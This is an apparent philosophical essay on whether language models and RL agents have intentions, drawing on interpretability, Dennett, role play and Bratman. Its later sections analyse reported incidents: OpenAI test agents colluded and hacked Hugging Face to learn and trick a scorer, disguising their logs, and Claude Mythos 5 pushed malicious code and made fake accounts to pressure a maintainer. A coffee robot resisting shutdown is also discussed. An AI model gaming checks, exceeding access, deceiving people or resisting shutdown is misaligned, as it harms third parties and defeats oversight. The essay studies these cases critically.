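A model's behaviour can depend on an outcome without any internal state that functions as an intention. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, has looked for such states in research on the internals of language models, and discusses the results in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*. He starts by contrasting the belief that there is beer in the fridge with the intention to put some there. If the fridge is empty, someone with the belief should change their mind, while someone with the intention should go to the shop. Philosophers say that the belief has a descriptive function and the intention a directive one.

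Williams adds four more marks of intention, drawing heavily on Bratman. Intentions can concern the distant future as well as the next second. They can be as vague as getting a well-paid job or as exact as a dancer's next step. They commit a person to one option, and they interact with other plans. He doesn't expect a clear answer in every case, because a state could have some of these marks and lack others.

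One of his candidates is the function vector, a pattern of activity that Eric Todd and colleagues found in models working out a task from examples. Given "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a model continues with "down". The researchers extracted the pattern for finding opposites and inserted it while a model was processing the single word "common", and the model produced "rare". The pattern represents a general kind of task and makes the model perform it, so it directs the model in a fairly abstract way.

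The other candidate is the rhyme word that Claude represented before it began its line about the starving rabbit. Suppressing that representation also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, so it helped direct the line rather than only marking "rabbit" as a likely ending. By contrast, some of the models that Ma and Rui tested represented the coming rhyme at the line break but didn't use it there to direct what they wrote.

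Williams sees a complication because "function" can mean either what a thing causes or, in a richer sense, the effect that explains why it was kept. A heart both pumps blood and makes a noise, but only pumping is its function in the richer sense, because pumping kept earlier animals with hearts alive. A model writes nothing during pretraining, so a state that directs its writing might be a by-product of learning to predict. When the model generates text during training, training can preserve a state because of the text it leads to. Williams therefore thinks some models could have directive states in the richer sense, while others have them only in the causal sense.

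RL could change whether a model's states qualify on this point, because it strengthens whatever produced rewarded text. But that judgment, like Butlin's about the mimic, depends on a system's history, not on what its states now do. If directive states are identified by what they cause, steering experiments have found them in base models too. Williams himself is now questioning whether people need to know a system's history to tell what it represents.

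Williams finds the models weakest on commitment, one of the marks of intention. When Claude reached the end of the first line, representations of "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it" were all active and seemed to influence what followed. The model also picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so it might end the next line with "rabbit" on most attempts and with another word on the rest. Williams considers this a bias towards an outcome rather than an intention, which would require the model to settle on one word and rule out the others.

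The random choice of words is probably the less important part of this objection. Developers can make a model always choose its most probable word, and the competing representations would still be active. Some of the options also close quickly. Once Claude has written "His hunger was like a starving", the line can hardly end with "habit", so the words already written determine an ending that the internal activity had left open.

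In the Sokoban network, which learned by RL, the more active of two rival routes suppresses the other, so the network does something like settling on one internally. A language model might learn to do the same if keeping several plans active led to inconsistent actions and lost reward, but Williams suspects that the obstacle may be more basic, because networks always have many features active at once. Researchers could test whether a model has committed itself to "rabbit" by nudging it towards "habit" at different points in the line. If it has, a small nudge shouldn't change the ending even early on, when the words already written still allow both endings.

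Some philosophers reject Williams's approach. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues against classifying an internal state as a belief, desire or intention just because it performs the functions typical of one. Its title suggests that evidence about behaviour is also needed. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, hold that language models can't plausibly have the kinds of intention that give words literal meaning. Williams's mixed result doesn't refute them, since choosing a rhyme isn't the same as meaning something by it, but it does make it harder to claim that nothing in a model resembles an intention.

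### Representing the world and being disposed to act

Intentions need representations, because nobody can intend an outcome without representing it in some way. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a 2026 article, go through five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation and argue that language models meet them all:

| Condition | What it requires of an internal state |
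|---|---|
| Information | It carries information about the world |
| Causal efficacy | It helps to produce behaviour |
| Reasoning | It takes part in familiar patterns of reasoning |
| Structure | Its relations to other states mirror relations in the world |
| Selection | It arose through a selective process, such as evolution or training |

Their main example is a network that learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. Researchers used probes on its activity to identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The network's training involved no reward, so a model can qualify as having representations without RL.

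Goldstein and Levinstein are much less certain that models have dispositions to act. They ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by its promoting a goal, because beliefs, desires and intentions are supposed to explain what somebody does in many different situations. Representationalism requires the right internal states, while interpretationism requires that attributing beliefs and desires explain the behaviour well enough. The way models play games suggests planned action, which would be evidence of such dispositions, but Goldstein and Levinstein call the evidence inconclusive.

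RL could matter more here because it can make a model pursue the same outcome under more conditions. For example, the late version of o3 followed what it believed its grader wanted across many coding tasks and in tests of honesty. Further training might also make a model's behaviour more rigid without making it better explained by any goal. A model that always adds a cheerful greeting has a very stable disposition, but explaining it doesn't require a desire or an intention.

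In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing but predict tokens. A training objective doesn't fully describe what the trained system does. By the same reasoning, the fact that RL rewards outcomes doesn't show that the trained model represents those outcomes or acts in order to bring them about.

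### Acting for reasons

A person acts for a reason when some consideration explains why they acted and also counted, for them, in favour of the action. For example, Clara sets her alarm because it will wake her. On this account, planning is closely related to acting for reasons, since a system that plans takes an action because of the outcome it represents the action as leading to.

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2024) distinguishes several forms of agency. He argues that artificial RL systems meet plausible conditions for the most basic form, which he calls minimal agency. Systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead are capable of a further form, which "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

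In the game with the key and the chest, DQN takes the key without representing the chest. Before choosing the key, a program that searched ahead would compare opening the chest with taking the coin. It would switch to the coin as soon as it received the information that the chest was empty.

More RL doesn't automatically turn a minimal agent into one that acts for reasons. More training might make DQN's estimates more accurate without leading it to search ahead. RL can produce planning when planning increases reward, as it did in the Sokoban network, though it is unclear whether that network compares plans enough to count as searching.

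A language model can search in a more familiar way by writing out two courses of action and their likely consequences. If editing a predicted consequence changed the model's choice accordingly, that would be good evidence that the prediction was its reason for choosing. RL could make such deliberation more frequent and effective, but so could supervised fine-tuning on another model's deliberations. Whether a model acts for reasons would then depend on how it now makes its choices, even if Butlin uses its training history to decide whether it is an agent.

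*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) sets a lower standard for intention. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, and model-free RL resembles System 1. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that the ordinary idea of intent suggests planning and a causal model of the world, but they argue that model-free agents can have intent without either. Their concern is partly practical. Some harms, such as deception, are defined in terms of intent, so preventing them requires identifying the intent behind them.

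People can act intentionally without deliberating. A goalkeeper who dives to his left intends to stop the ball, though he had no time to compare his options. But he knows what the dive is for and could explain it if asked, whereas DQN has no comparable understanding of why it takes the key. The example shows that intent doesn't require planning at the moment of action, but intent may still require some representation of the outcome.

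A system could also fall between intending and merely reacting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that beings incapable of intentional action seem able to exhibit genuine agency. DQN could be such a being, acting in Butlin's minimal sense without intending anything. If Ashton and Franklin are right, however, RL has already produced intention, and more RL would only change what the system intends. On either view, a model-free agent lacks the commitments that Bratman describes, because it can respond to each situation without having settled anything beforehand.

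### Whose purposes they are

Even if a future language model represented outcomes, compared them and stuck to its decisions, the philosopher Nicholas Shea would ask where its purposes came from. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, a November summary of a paper in *Mind & Language*, Shea (2026) accepts that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but argues that these are imposed from outside, whereas living things have purposes of their own. In nature, he says, purposes arise together with goal-directed behaviour in a way that is missing from current AI systems, even those that pursue goals their developers didn't want.

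Shea doesn't think that only organic things could have purposes of their own. He sees tiny hints that AI systems could move in that direction, and wants people to recognise the path so they can choose another and keep AI as a tool.

His distinction matters less for intention than it may seem to. A lawyer who drafts a client's will intends to divide the estate as the client wishes, although the purpose came from the client. Someone could reply that the lawyer took on this purpose to serve her own, such as earning a living, and that nothing parallel happens in a model. But her reasons for taking the job don't determine whether she has settled on a division of the estate, looks for ways to achieve it and rejects clauses that conflict with it.

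More RL of the present kind wouldn't change Shea's verdict, because developers choose the tasks and the rewards. The o3 versions that favoured their grader over users would still be pursuing a purpose that came from outside them. But Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, also says that systems become more agentive as they gain ways to keep their representations consistent and their behaviour unified in purpose, and that engineers will have to provide these through architecture or training. RL could encourage such unity by rewarding success on long tasks, since a system whose actions undermine each other will often fail.

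Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the future of AI, puts more weight on what training selects. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) contrasts training with evolution, which selected among whole organisms that had to survive to reproduce. AI developers select parameters, designs and training methods because they perform useful tasks, and a system's own survival isn't part of the objective. He compares this to breeding dogs and cattle. He thinks the result is "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or a role.

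Drexler accepts that models can behave as if they wanted to survive, because they learn from text by people who did want to and can reproduce the pattern in contexts that prompt it. He also lists RL among the things that can produce goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour. He calls this contingent agency, because it comes from particular design choices that developers could change. But he points out that people outside the system specify the reward, and that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play.

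That is true if the games simply start and the system is rewarded for winning. It is less clear for other kinds of RL. If reward depended on how many games a system got to play, training would favour whatever behaviour led to more games. On Drexler's account, more RL could therefore create further contingent goals, depending on what developers reward. It wouldn't create the foundational drives that evolution gave animals unless developers selected partly for a system's own persistence.

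The philosopher Maarten Boudry takes a stricter view in *What Does AI Want?*, where he says that people use "goal" for two different things. Evolved creatures have drives that hold in every context and belong to a self that seeks to preserve itself, whereas AI systems have narrow, context-dependent targets that involve no self. He applies the same distinction to deception. A moth whose wings mislead predators has no conscious intention, but its genes have a stake in the result because they spread if the trick works. A deployed language model has no such stake, so in his view it shows only the appearance of deception.

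Having a stake of this kind is neither sufficient nor necessary for having an intention. The moth has one but doesn't make decisions or adjust plans. A woman who lies to protect a stranger may gain nothing for herself or her genes, yet she intends to deceive. Boudry's argument is stronger against the expectation that AI systems will compete for power as animals do, because that expectation often relies on drives that evolution produced and training may not.

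Boudry also says that language models sit idle until somebody asks them for something. An idle model has no task to pursue, but that tells us little about a model that has been working on a task for several days. A reader of his essay replied that agents now pursue goals over longer and longer periods. More RL of the usual kind wouldn't change Boudry's verdict, however long the tasks became. He does think that millions of rounds of selection among systems that copied themselves in the wild could produce real drives, and he supports banning the release of such systems.

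A system can resist being switched off without valuing its own survival. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that can fetch coffee only if nobody turns it off first. If the robot prevents someone from turning it off, then by their definition it intends to stay on as a means of getting the coffee. If the coffee were guaranteed some other way, the robot would have no reason to prevent the shutdown. Drexler would call this contingent agency, and RL on long tasks could encourage it whenever staying on is part of finishing the task.

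## Whether the intentions people see in deployed agents are real

In July 2026, agents undergoing a security test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no one had asked them to. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and some 700 of them joined the attack.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examined more than a thousand transcripts to find out what the agents were trying to do. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), explains that many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. Within hours, these agents had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject those answers. They seem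 to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

This explanation relies on words like "thought" and "expect". People who accept the same facts disagree about whether such words describe something real in the agents.

### Beliefs and goals as patterns in behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose idea MacDermott and colleagues turned into a score, described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, you apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume that the thing works as its makers intended, so you expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing how it is wired. From the intentional stance, you work out what the thing believes and wants, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. Anyone who knows chess can assume that a strong chess program is trying to win and predict that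 it will take an undefended queen, though nobody can predict its moves from its circuits.

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them explains and predicts its behaviour well enough. In his 1991 paper "Real Patterns", Dennett offered a standard for "well enough": a pattern is real if it lets you describe the data more briefly than listing them item by item. One of his examples is a picture made of 900 dots in alternating black and white bars, with some dots flipped at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If a fraction $e$ of the dots are wrong, describing the bars and then correcting the errors takes about

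$$L + 900\,\big[-e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)\big]$$

bits, where $L$ is the short description of the bars. With one dot in ten flipped, the corrections cost about 422 bits, so the bars are a real pattern despite the errors. With one in four flipped, they cost about 730. With half of them flipped they cost all 900, and the bars no longer help.

For the July agents, the equivalent of the bars is a sentence such as "they believed in a strict scorer and wanted to get past it", which explains much behaviour that otherwise looks senseless. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, reports that OpenAI's actual grader checked only whether the answer was right, so the agents could have submitted their answers and stopped. Someone who knew how that grader worked, but not what the agents had written about it, would have predicted their behaviour wrongly. The best reason to speak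 of belief here is that the agents' behaviour fits the grader they described to each other rather than the one that existed.

Some of the agents' behaviour doesn't fit the intentions people see in them. Many agents tried to make the record of their actions look legitimate, but Wijk and colleagues noticed that they made no apparent attempt to alter their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read. An interpretationist can treat this as a few exceptions to a real pattern, though too many such exceptions would mean that some other description fits better.

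Interpretationism also has a drawback, because successfully attributing beliefs and goals to a system doesn't show how the system produces its behaviour. In ordinary chess, the intentional stance works equally well on Shannon's search program and his dictionary of positions, although only the search program plans.

### A model that plays a character

In a 2023 paper, AI researcher Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. The character may be helpful, deceitful or afraid of being switched off, and people can describe it in ordinary psychological terms without applying those terms to the model underneath.

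"Role play with large language models" gives the example of a game of twenty questions, in which a model says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If you regenerate its final reply, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A person who had thought of a teapot would name the teapot each time. The model had never settled on an object and was only playing the part of someone who had.

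The role-play view doesn't compete with the intentional stance at every point, because the stance works on characters too. Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, points out that Hamlet is only words on a page, yet it is reasonable to say that he wants justice. The two views differ over how far the aim should hold when circumstances change:

| Change | If the model itself has the aim | If the model plays a character who has it |
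|---|---|---|
| Assure the agent that its answer will pass | It stops | It may go on, if the story seems unfinished |
| Keep the scoring but remove any hint of a hacking contest | It still looks for a way to pass | It may become an ordinary, honest worker |
| Rerun the agent many times from the same point | The means vary but the end stays the same | The ends vary too |
| Offer a dull route to the same score | It takes the dull route | It prefers what suits the character |

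Role play better explains the tone of the July messages. One agent that found the others wrote "OH MY GOD!", which didn't improve its score but is what a character in a thriller might say. Role play may also help explain why the agents started working together so quickly. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was gathering pace soon joined it. An agent that reads hundreds of messages from a team of conspirators has a strong cue to act like one of them.

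An aim better explains why the agents spent days trying one approach after another, always focused on the scorer. The evidence isn't decisive, because agents that run the same model on similar tasks and read each other's messages would probably also converge on one story.

RL can also make the predictions in the two columns almost the same. If training keeps rewarding a character who finds some way to pass, the model may come to play that character whatever the prompt says. We should then expect nearly the same behavior whether we attribute the aim to the character or to the model. Andreas's work on base models suggested that training could select an available purpose in this way.

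### The argument over Patel's account

Dwarkesh Patel described the incident as the rise and fall of three secret "civilizations". He portrays the agents as desperate, says they become "giddy with excitement" when they find each other, and suggests they probably feel as if they have spent a week banging their heads against a wall.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth replied that Dwarkesh Patel's account was "dangerously misleading". *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprints and endorses the core of his argument. Seth says that agents don't experience anything and don't assume, think, want or figure things out. In his view they only run their code, "just as water finds its way down a slope". He fears that describing agents in human terms distracts from OpenAI's lax precautions, leads people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and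 encourages calls for AI rights.

Seth is right that Patel had no evidence of feelings, since an excited transcript shows only that the agent writes as excited people do. But Seth lists "assumed" alongside "felt", and the two need different evidence. Saying that an agent assumed the scorer was strict means that its behaviour depended on a representation of a strict scorer, which people can check without settling whether the agent has experiences. The comparison with water also fails on the most important point, because water doesn't pass up a direct way down due to a mistake about what lies at the bottom. The agents had an answer that would have passed, but they kept working because they were mistaken about the grader.

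Marcus also quotes the investor Jared Kubin, who says that the agents "literally just wrote text files and directory names to a shared drive". That is accurate, and it is a good reason not to call them a "civilization". But Kubin describes only what the agents did, which doesn't rule out that they did it with an aim.

Even within Google DeepMind, two philosophers take opposite sides in this disagreement, according to *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026). Atoosa Kasirzadeh wants researchers to drop loaded words such as "self-sacrificing". Henry Shevlin warns of "insufficient anthropomorphism", because people who think of these systems as tools will expect them to be more passive and less capable than they are.

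Goedecke agrees with Shevlin and argues that people predict agents better by treating them as human-like than as mere programs. He says the human-like view would lead people to expect the persuasion, division of labour and quarrels seen in July, while someone who regards agents as mere programs needs a new explanation for each. However, he is mostly explaining these behaviours after the fact, and the comparison with people can also mislead, since few people would spend days breaking into a company to pass a test they believed impossible. Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means* distinguishes two forms of anthropomorphism. The weak form uses human words to predict what an agent will do, and the strong form treats the agent as human in every respect. Only the strong form implies that an agent would find the test too trivial to be worth the trouble.

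#### Where the trying came from

In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to people in the industry who treat what a model is trying to do as the only explanation worth having. They neglect the design stance, which would lead them to ask what the designers were trying to get the model to do. He thinks this moves responsibility from the companies' decisions to the machine. He doesn't object to asking what a model is trying to do, and says he often asks it himself.

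The design stance does explain how training could have encouraged the agents' behavior, which the agents' reasons leave out. According to Patel, OpenAI was training the main model involved to work with other agents and to keep trying when a task seems impossible, and sometimes gave it tasks that really were impossible. Cheating and exchanging messages would have helped the agents score higher in training, so RL would have strengthened both. OpenAI could have learned much of this from its own training records, without attributing beliefs to the agents.

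GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. Without knowing how many agents ran on each model, we can't tell from that share which model was more inclined to join, so we can't conclude that Sol behaved better because of different training.

Neither stance is enough alone, as Salvaggio accepts. The training history explains why the agents were persistent, but not why they kept trying to get past a check that didn't exist. His warning applies to anyone who hears that the agents "wanted" to cheat and stops asking who trained them to be so persistent.

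#### Wanting without feeling

The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to answer worries about extinction by questioning whether AI has wants. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls making this argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2025, and now regards his old arguments as the kind people think of before they have thought hard about the subject. As Cheung quotes him, he now defines a want as "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims" that result from training, rather than as a felt urge. By that definition, he thinks the Hugging Face incident and others like it have shown "beyond all reasonable doubt" that AI can have wants.

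This is close to the working definition of a goal used here, and it is a form of interpretationism because it depends on what it is reasonable to think. It avoids Seth's objection to the word "want" by leaving out the feeling he objects to, but it doesn't specify which aim a system has. Cheung also says that a model trained with a reward wants the reward, but the network that ran past its coin shows that this doesn't follow.

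The philosopher Raphaël Millière takes a middle position, holding that claims about an agent's aims must pass a counterfactual test by correctly predicting what the agent would have done in different circumstances. This test is useful for assessing the claim that some agents "sacrificed" themselves by running experiments for the group that put their own tasks at risk. Patel mentions a debate about whether these agents gave something up for the others or had no chance of passing anyway. Seth answers "Neither", but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about agents with a good chance of passing. Some of those agents should also have volunteered if the agents put the group first, but they should have refused if agents volunteered only because they had nothing to lose.

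Wijk and colleagues report that the recruiting agents looked for others with little of their budget left, and that one told its target it would lose no scoring value by accepting. This favours the less heroic description, that the agents who joined had little to lose, but it is stronger evidence about who was invited than about who would have accepted. OpenAI could settle the matter by giving the same invitation to agents with solvable tasks.

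### Replays in which the target was a real person

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July and then ran the kind of experiments Millière's test requires. Its staff had asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against cyber misuse were off. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it, but no harm resulted.

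The model's written reasoning often contained the excuse that its targets were part of the simulation. If this belief explained the attacks, removing it should have made them rarer. AISI (2026) replayed the scenario in a simulated copy and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) say in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model had invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. They also found that it frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They saw similar results in models from other companies.

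The belief in a simulation seems to have been an excuse and not the reason for the attack, since the attack went ahead whether or not the excuse was available. Similarly, the manager who chose his cousin's firm and told everyone it was the cheapest would have chosen it at any price. This also counts against a simple version of the role-play explanation. If the model attacked because it was playing a hacker in a game, it should have acted differently when told that the game was affecting a real person.

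The model may also not have believed what it was told. The replay was a simulation, so a model that doubted the statement would have been right. Højmark and colleagues kept their claims about graders out of the prompt for this reason. The model's answers to direct questions count somewhat against this explanation, but a model can accept a premise when asked about it and ignore it while working, as Gemma2 often did when it calculated the best button and pressed another.

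On an interpretationist view, a belief that appears in a model's answers but has no effect on its actions is at best partly a belief. The replays are therefore evidence that Mythos 5's statements about harm are a poor guide to its conduct, but not that it meant to harm anyone. By Ward and colleagues' test, the model intended harm only if it was trying to cause it, and the harm was more likely a side effect to which the model gave too little weight. To find out whether the model intended the attack as a means, AISI could give it the protected data halfway through. If the model then stopped, it was attacking to get the data. If it carried on, either the attack had become an end in itself or the model was following a routine.

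Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and more often said that they were being tested. They may have become more careful of other people or better at recognising a test, and we can't tell which from the attack rate alone.

### Lessons from research on apes

In the 1960s and 1970s, several groups of researchers taught chimpanzees and other apes to use signs, and some concluded that the animals had learned language. The best-known researcher to reverse that conclusion was the psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had raised a chimpanzee named Nim. When Terrace studied the video recordings, he found that many of the chimpanzee's signs followed those of Nim's teachers, and that Nim's longer strings of signs were mostly repetition.

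In the 2025 paper *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and his colleagues argue that research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, repeats the faults of the ape studies. They say researchers attribute human traits to models too readily, rely on striking anecdotes, and often work without a clear hypothesis or a control condition that could prove them wrong.

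Public discussion of the July incident is full of the first two faults. People have formed their impression of more than 70,000 messages and files from a few excited messages and the word "collective". The METR and Redwood investigation is more careful, because Wijk and colleagues classified messages in bulk and searched for cases that might contradict their view. But they had only the incident itself, with no comparison group of agents that knew how the grader worked. AISI's replays are closer to what Summerfield and colleagues ask for, because AISI changed one fact and measured whether the behaviour changed.

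Friedman and Duede made a related case in 2026 for grounding attributions of beliefs and intentions in behaviour. Mythos 5 shows why relying on internal evidence alone would be risky. Suppose researchers found a pattern in the model's activity that was present whenever the model said its target was a real person, and they labelled it "believes that people could get hurt". If the pattern made no difference to whether the model attacked, the label would overstate what the pattern does. Researchers still need internal evidence to tell planning from habit, as the dictionary of chess positions shows, but they have to name internal states according to how those states affect the system's behaviour.

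### What depends on the answer

The danger doesn't depend on whether the intention is real. The owners of a compromised server have to repair it whether the intruder had an aim, was playing a role or was following a habit. Shanahan and his coauthors warned in 2023 that a model playing a character who fears for its survival could do as much harm as a frightened person if it could send email or use other tools. Salvaggio agrees that a system has acted in the world when its text causes code to run, with or without intent. OpenAI and AISI could have limited their agents' access without settling whether the agents had intentions.

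Järviniemi and colleagues similarly recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because the same reasoning appeared when the people were real.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says that talk of autonomy or intent lets the company escape responsibility while making its products look powerful. Goedecke replies that if a group of overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI would still be to blame, even though interns have minds. He is right that a company can be at fault for what its agents do even if they have minds too. But Khlaaf is worried about what people will conclude, and a headline about rogue machines may well lead them to ask fewer questions about OpenAI's precautions.

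Intention matters more for judging the conduct itself. Anthropic called Mythos 5's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". If the model had really represented the maintainer as part of a game, the fake accounts would have been closer to a bluff in poker. Whether "dishonesty" is a fair word depends on what the model represented about the person it was misleading and whether that affected its actions.

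Predicting what agents will do may also depend on knowing their intentions. If the July agents were trying to get a passing score, giving them solvable tasks and telling them how the grader worked should have prevented most of the trouble. If they were disposed to help any group of agents that asked, those changes would have helped less than keeping the agents apart. If they were playing the role of hackers because a hacking test suggests it, the same model might behave well when doing accounting work.

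Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans, which is consistent with two different aims. The agents might aim to trick only automated checks, in which case they would be honest with a manager who reads their work but not with software that approves their expenses. Or they might aim to get past whatever check they expect, in which case they would deceive the manager too. In July the agents expected only a machine to check their work, so their transcripts can't show which aim they had.
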